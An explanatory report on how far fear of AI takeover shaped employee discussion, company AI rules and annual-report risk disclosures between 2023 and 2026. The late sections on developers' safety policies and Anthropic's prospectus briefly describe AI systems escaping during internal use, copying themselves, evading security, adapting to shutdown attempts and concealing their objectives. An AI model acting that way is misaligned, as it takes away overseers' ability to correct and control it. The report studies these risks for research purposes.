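According to Bloomberg, when Google's management discussed ethics in public, it tended to talk more about a future all-powerful technology beyond human control than about everyday harms. Some critics saw this as marketing. Staff who had spent months arguing that Bard gave dangerous advice might well have found this emphasis galling.

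A similar contrast appeared at Microsoft. Fortune (2023) describes a leaked recording in which executives told the ethics team that Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott were pressing the whole company to build OpenAI's technology into its products. Scott later signed the extinction statement in May 2023. He may have thought that a chatbot in a search engine had nothing to do with extinction. That position is consistent, but it meant that a leader's fear for humanity did not help an employee who wanted to delay a launch.

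The reports probably understate how many people at these companies worried about takeover. Many of the employees quoted had worked on AI ethics, which usually dealt with bias and misinformation, and the reporters were writing about rushed products. Geoffrey Hinton, for one, was still at Google during much of this.

### A company where most people expected the worst

Takeover was an ordinary topic at Conjecture, a small London company founded to work on AI alignment. In April 2023 the company asked its staff how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction, and 23 people responded. One rejected the premise and two skipped one of the questions.

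| Cause of extinction | Median | Mean | Most common range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI getting out of control | 70% | 59% | 60–80% |
| AI in general, including misuse | 80% | 71% | above 80% |

Some respondents found the questions hard to answer because they set no deadline. On a separate question about when someone would build human-level AI, most of the 18 usable answers were around 2030 or 2035. Respondents knew that the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting 2031, which may have influenced their answers.

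These numbers are far above Tontchev's 20 per cent, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. People who think extinction is likely and close have a strong reason to join a company like Conjecture, and others would probably work elsewhere. A reader made this point when the company published the results, and added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI employees would be much stronger evidence. Tontchev's 300 reactions came from Facebook, but nobody there seems to have published a survey.

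The results show that the median member of Conjecture's team expected extinction, so colleagues there could go straight to discussing what to do about it. Tontchev, by contrast, needed 74 minutes of reading time just to persuade his colleagues that the subject deserved attention.

### The letter that OpenAI's board may never have received

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. If the report is accurate, their letter is that year's most dramatic case of employees raising such a fear inside a company. The discovery was an algorithm called Q*, which, according to The Decoder, could solve school-level maths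 problems.

Reuters relied on two unnamed people for its report and had not seen the letter. The staff said to have written it did not respond to requests for comment. The sources described the letter as one of several grievances, including a worry that the company was selling advances before it understood their consequences. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* cites both this report and one in The Verge, whose single source said that the board never received such a letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) relates that two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same and doubted that anyone had written one.

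The accounts are partly compatible. Researchers could have written a letter that never reached the board, and people close to the board might not have known it existed. But a letter the directors never received can't have helped persuade them to dismiss Altman, so at least one set of sources was wrong about its importance.

Later evidence mostly counts against the idea that fear of a dangerous discovery led to the dismissal. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. OpenAI wrote that summary after Altman had returned, so it had an interest in a calm explanation. Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo. The memo came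 from him alone, but Reuters had described a letter from several researchers.

Sworn testimony from 2026 complicates the claim that safety played no part. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The matter is serious and concerns safety, but the dispute is about honesty and procedure. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, later argued in The Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). People can hold that view without expecting a takeover.

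### Ordinary firms

Ordinary firms such as banks, hospitals, law offices and shops must have discussed an AI takeover in 2023, given how many people had read the warnings, but hardly anyone seems to have published a first-hand account, such as a staff-meeting record, an internal talk or a message-board thread. The workshops run by Woodruff and colleagues come closest, but takeover came up there only in passing.

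Most workplace talk leaves no public trace, and the talk that does become public is unusual. Tontchev published his note because he wanted more people to read it, and Google's employees spoke to reporters because they thought their managers weren't listening. Nobody has a similar reason to publicize a casual lunchtime conversation about *The Terminator*.

Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. Several people at Google told Bloomberg that new community guidelines, meant to reduce toxicity, had made it harder to voice doubts on internal channels. Departing OpenAI staff faced an exit agreement that restricted criticism of the company and put their vested shares at risk. According to Fortune, the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his shares to avoid being bound by it. Altman said the company had never taken anyone's shares back and that the provision should never have been there.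 Both cases come from AI developers, and there is no sign that a typical employer tried to stop its staff talking about takeover.

### Imminent, distant, fictional or a reason for care

People who talked about takeover at work framed it in a few recurring ways, and each implied something different about what colleagues should do. Those who treated it as imminent were mostly specialists. The clearest example is the staff at Conjecture who expected human-level AI by 2030, and the disputed letter at OpenAI would be another. If the danger is a few years away, the obvious response is to stop development, or at least to warn whoever can stop it.

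Tontchev presented takeover as a research problem whose deadline was far off, but not comfortably far. He wanted colleagues to read more and perhaps change jobs, but he did not ask Meta to halt anything. This was probably the easiest version of the argument for an employee of an AI company to make, because readers could accept all of it without having to stop their work right away.

The label "science fiction" usually ended the discussion, and Tontchev tried to prevent this by denying that his argument was science fiction. But people also used the label to mention a fear without having to defend it. At the Google workshop, for example, the advertising worker who brought up an AI team acting without consent also called the idea "still pretty sci-fi."

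The fourth way was to treat AI as a reason for general caution, whether or not it might ever take over. People could sign the pause letter, for example, because they worried about propaganda or lost jobs. The Google and Microsoft staff who wanted slower launches had their own reasons, but someone who feared a takeover could have supported all their requests.

The two groups differ on whether mistakes can be fixed afterwards. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later". The ethics staff could answer that some users would be hurt before the fix arrived. Someone who feared a sudden takeover would say that there might be no chance to fix the mistake.

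## Did the fear change company rules and risk reports?

Companies rarely explain in public why they adopted a rule, but what the rule covers can hint at the reason. A company that feared an AI takeover would presumably limit what AI systems could do on their own. It might forbid staff to run agents such as Auto-GPT, require that someone could always shut a system down, or refuse to use models above a certain level of ability. A company worried about ordinary business risks, such as leaked secrets, mistakes, copyright claims and hacking, would instead make rules about what employees type into a chatbot and how far they rely on its answers.

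A company could ban chatbots completely because it fears leaks or because it fears an AI takeover. One way to tell which is to look at what would persuade it to lift the ban. A private version of the chatbot would satisfy a company worried about leaks, but not one worried about takeover, since the model would be just as capable.

### The chatbot bans of 2023

On 1 May 2023, the day the New York Times reported Hinton's departure from Google, Samsung Electronics banned staff at one of its biggest divisions from using ChatGPT and similar tools. The memo cited "growing concerns about security risks", which referred to leaks of company data rather than the dangers Hinton had warned about. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, writes that one employee had reportedly pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to fix a faulty database, and another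 had uploaded an entire meeting to get the minutes written. The Star's *Samsung bans staff’s AI use after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023) adds that Samsung was worried about data stored on outside servers, where it would be hard to delete and might reach other users.

Samsung soon said that the ban was temporary, and it planned to build its own AI tools for translating and summarising documents. These plans suggest that the company was not afraid of AI itself.

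Apple restricted some employees' use of ChatGPT and the coding tool GitHub Copilot later the same month, also for fear of leaks, according to *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023). JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT by then. In January, two months before the pause letter, Amazon had warned employees not to upload confidential information, so the letter can't have prompted that warning.

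The companies selling AI evidently thought that concerns about data were holding customers back. In April OpenAI added a setting that let users keep their chats out of its training data. Microsoft was reportedly preparing a private version for businesses that could cost ten times as much as the ordinary one, and IBM's chief executive promised customers "full control of their data". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August, it promised not to train on customers' data. *Big company CEOs ignore A.I. at their own peril* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) calls such training a major concern for large companies. These products offered customers control over their information, and none of them was a weaker model.

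Companies' official reasons may be incomplete. A manager who privately feared an AI takeover would find it much easier to cite a data leak in a memo, and outsiders know Apple's reasons only from one newspaper's account of an internal document. But the leaks at Samsung are enough to explain its ban.

### What technology chiefs were worried about

Most companies didn't ban chatbots. Evanta, which runs networks for executives, polled 350 chief information officers in June 2023, about three months after the pause letter and only weeks after the extinction statement. *CIO Community Pulse on AI & Your Business* (2023) reports that only 7 per cent barred all employees from using AI tools. Another 28 per cent let some employees use them, 23 per cent let everyone, and 42 per cent were still working out an approach. Despite the recent warnings, 85 per cent had a positive outlook on generative AI and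 3 per cent a negative one.

Data privacy and security were the top concerns in Evanta's poll, at 23 per cent each. The CIOs' comments were mostly about whether they could trust the results. About half of the sample must have named another concern or none. Evanta doesn't give a full breakdown, so a few may have named loss of control. Most of the CIOs Gartner surveyed expressed some concern about losing control, but Gartner had named that danger in its question.

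Alan Murray, Fortune's chief executive, heard something similar when he led a dinner discussion for technology chiefs that September. In *Chief technology officers are concerned about Generative AI’s ‘shiny object’ problem*, Gordon and Murray (2023) report his surprise that the guests seemed more focused on risks than opportunities. The risks he lists are the demand for computing power, the protection of company data, uncertainty over intellectual property, and made-up answers. The "shiny object" problem was that chief executives, boards and colleagues kept asking why the company wasn't adopting AI faster. One guest said that misuse was the biggest concern. Murray's summary is weak evidence because it covers only one dinner, which a chip company sponsored, but it counts against the idea that frightened boards were holding the technology back.

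Firms were also slow to deal with the risks they did recognise. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32 per cent of respondents said they were taking measures against inaccurate output. The share managing AI's cybersecurity risks was 38 per cent, down from 51 per cent the year before, according to *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*. Different people may have answered each year, and firms that had only just begun using AI would lower the average. Still, one would expect the cybersecurity share to rise if the warnings of 2023 had made companies more careful about AI in general.

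### AI in American annual reports

American law requires listed companies to file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes the most significant risks to their business or shares. A false or incomplete report can lead to fines, lawsuits or prosecution. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports, covering 2020 to 2024, for AI-related words.

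The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024, and most of the rise came after 2022. The timing fits the spread of chatbots and a response to the warnings of 2023 equally well. The SEC was also pressing companies to be more truthful about AI.

To find out what worried the companies, the researchers read the sentences about AI risk that 50 of them wrote in their reports for 2024. They chose the ten largest technology firms, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. They discarded headings and vague remarks, which left 444 sentences. Two researchers labelled each sentence independently and then settled their disagreements.

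| Type of AI risk | Average sentences per company |
|---|---|
| Legal (regulation, lawsuits, copyright) | 11 |
| Competitive (falling behind, cost of investment) | 8 |
| Societal (misuse, privacy, faulty systems) | 5 |
| Reputational | 2 |

Takeover would come under societal risks, which the researchers subdivided using a detailed list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The list includes AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human values, AI with dangerous capabilities, and people's loss of agency. The published counts show no company under any of these three.

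The most common societal category covered cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 23 of the 40 companies outside the big technology group mentioned it. The entries were typically less apocalyptic than the category sounds. Baker Hughes, an energy technology firm, expected attackers to use AI to make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging. When Meta wrote about lacking control, it meant control over other companies that use AI technologies.

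The 20 newcomers in the sample wrote mostly about laws and competitors, like the other companies. They are the most interesting group for this question because a general fear of AI might well lead companies to list AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. About a quarter of all companies did this.

The researchers found no mention of loss of control among 50 companies, but there could still be some among 7,000. If 14 per cent of companies had mentioned it, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The full sample of 50 suggests that the share is much lower than 14 per cent, though the researchers didn't pick all 50 at random. A few companies also made general remarks about AI safety that the researchers could not place in a narrower category.

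### British reports and the Anthropic prospectus

British reports show much the same pattern. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The table gives the share of all reports that mentioned each kind of AI risk, by year of publication.

| Kind of AI risk | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
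|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and strategy | 3.1% | 5.9% | 19.6% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Faults in AI systems | 3.1% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 24.2% |
| Regulation | 2.4% | 5.1% | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.0% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Any AI risk | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |

The biggest increase came in 2024, in the first reports to cover a full year of ChatGPT and the warnings. If directors were thinking about takeover when they approved those reports, it should appear in them.

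The table can't answer the question, because none of the ten categories that Jaworski and Sutton chose in advance was loss of control. If a sentence described a system acting on its own, the model would probably have labelled it as a fault. The model's sorting was also rough. When a person labelled the same passages, on average only a third of the labels chosen by either were chosen by both.

A smaller test is more useful here. Jaworski and Sutton gave the model 100 passages about AI risk and let it generate its own labels. It produced 107 labels for 96 of the passages, which the researchers merged into eight themes: regulation, cybersecurity and fraud, competition, data governance, model ethics, reputation, the workforce and dependence on suppliers. Loss of control was not among the themes. The sample is small, with passages from at most 15 large companies, but it comes from the relevant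 period, in reports published in 2023 and 2024.

Most of what companies wrote about AI risk lacked detail. In 2025 only 4.3 per cent of British reports described both a specific AI risk and a concrete step the company was taking to address it. A sentence about AI risk in an annual report is therefore weak evidence that anyone in the company had changed how they worked.

Companies also had an obvious reason to leave takeover out. The SEC asks about risks to the company, and a supermarket's lawyers would see little point in warning shareholders about human extinction. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue more generally that companies may omit broader harms for this reason, and that fear of liability also discourages candour. The reports are therefore weak evidence of what directors believed. They are more useful for judging whether the fear entered formal accounts of risk, which in ordinary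 companies it seems to have done rarely, if at all.

The form allows a company to raise the subject. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its public share sale, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes another warning that misaligned systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also told investors that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

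News coverage emphasized the length of Anthropic's filing. The risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But many of those pages cover other concerns, such as keeping key staff and a dispute with the Pentagon. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down a good deal (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Although Anthropic was founded on the fear of dangerous AI, it had to present that danger to investors as a commercial risk. Its warning that its models may develop faster than its safety measures goes on to discuss regulators,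 reputation and harm to the business.

### The AI developers' own rules

Two AI developers did adopt the kind of rules we would expect if fear of a takeover had influenced them. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

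A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that a system would need to master to gather resources and survive on its own, with nobody trying to stop it. Anthropic listed the possibility that a model "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the dangers of merely having one. It promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its precautions.

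OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It rates each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy". A model is critical for autonomy if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape despite OpenAI's security, or do AI research without any help. OpenAI's reasons would have been familiar to Tontchev's readers at Meta. Such a model might adapt to attempts to shut it down, and one that could do its own research might set off an intelligence explosion.

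On paper, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower after the company had added safeguards, and could develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. OpenAI admitted that the thresholds were speculative.

Specialists produced both sets of rules. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the group that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, for substantial advice, and its announcement credited the group with originating the broader framework behind the policy. At OpenAI, a new Preparedness team led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry developed the framework, which he described in a statement to the US Senate while the work was still under way. Neither company mentions a petition or campaign by its staff. But some of the specialists were worried themselves, and colleagues may have pushed for the rules in private.

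The timing also makes it unlikely that the developers got the idea from public alarm. ARC tested GPT-4 before the pause letter, so the concern behind the two policies was shaping tests before most of the public had heard of it.

Public alarm may still have affected when the developers published, through its influence on governments. Both documents refer to the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic also mentions policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Before its November summit, the British government was urging developers to adopt policies of this type. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes that, but says the company published its own policy because it wanted every leading developer to adopt one. OpenAI's update for the same summit lists autonomous replication among the risks the company planned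 to track.

The public would deserve some of the credit for changes in company rules and risk reports if voters' fears pushed ministers to act and ministers then pushed the companies. It is doubtful that voters' fears moved ministers, because Hinton, Altman and others were speaking to politicians directly in 2023 and could have persuaded them regardless of public opinion.

### Could the fear have worked indirectly?

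Fear of takeover might still have contributed to a rule about confidential data. Suppose a director reads the extinction statement and asks the head of technology what the company is doing about AI. The head of technology doesn't know how to prevent extinction, but sets up a committee, which writes a policy on confidential data and orders some training. The policy doesn't mention takeover, but without the director's fear the company might not have had one until the following year.

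This is plausible, but almost none of the evidence above would show it, because that evidence records the subject of a rule and not the conversation that led to it. The many CIOs who were still developing an approach in June 2023 could have been responding to a question like that, or just as easily to the discovery that many of their employees were already using ChatGPT. Because the warnings and the chatbots arrived in the same few months, a rise in the number of AI committees during 2023 would not distinguish their effects.

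Exact dates would help show why companies set up new committees. If many formed in the weeks after the warnings of 22 March or 30 May, at companies where hardly anyone yet used AI, that would suggest the warnings prompted them. Clusters after leaks or product launches would point to ordinary business reasons instead. Samsung's restrictions fit this second pattern, since they came within weeks of its employees' uploads.

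Board minutes would be even stronger evidence if they showed a director citing the pause letter or Hinton before the company took up the subject. Researchers could also ask the people who set up the committees what prompted them, though after three years many would probably give a tidier reason than the real one. Researchers could also compare companies whose directors attended an event like the Yale summit with similar companies whose directors did not, but the directors who chose to attend may have been about to set up a committee anyway.

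The fear could also have had the opposite effect. A director who associates AI risk with killer robots might dismiss the whole subject, including leaked data, or assume it is a matter for governments and laboratories. McKinsey's falling figure for cybersecurity is consistent with this too, but it is far too crude to confirm it.
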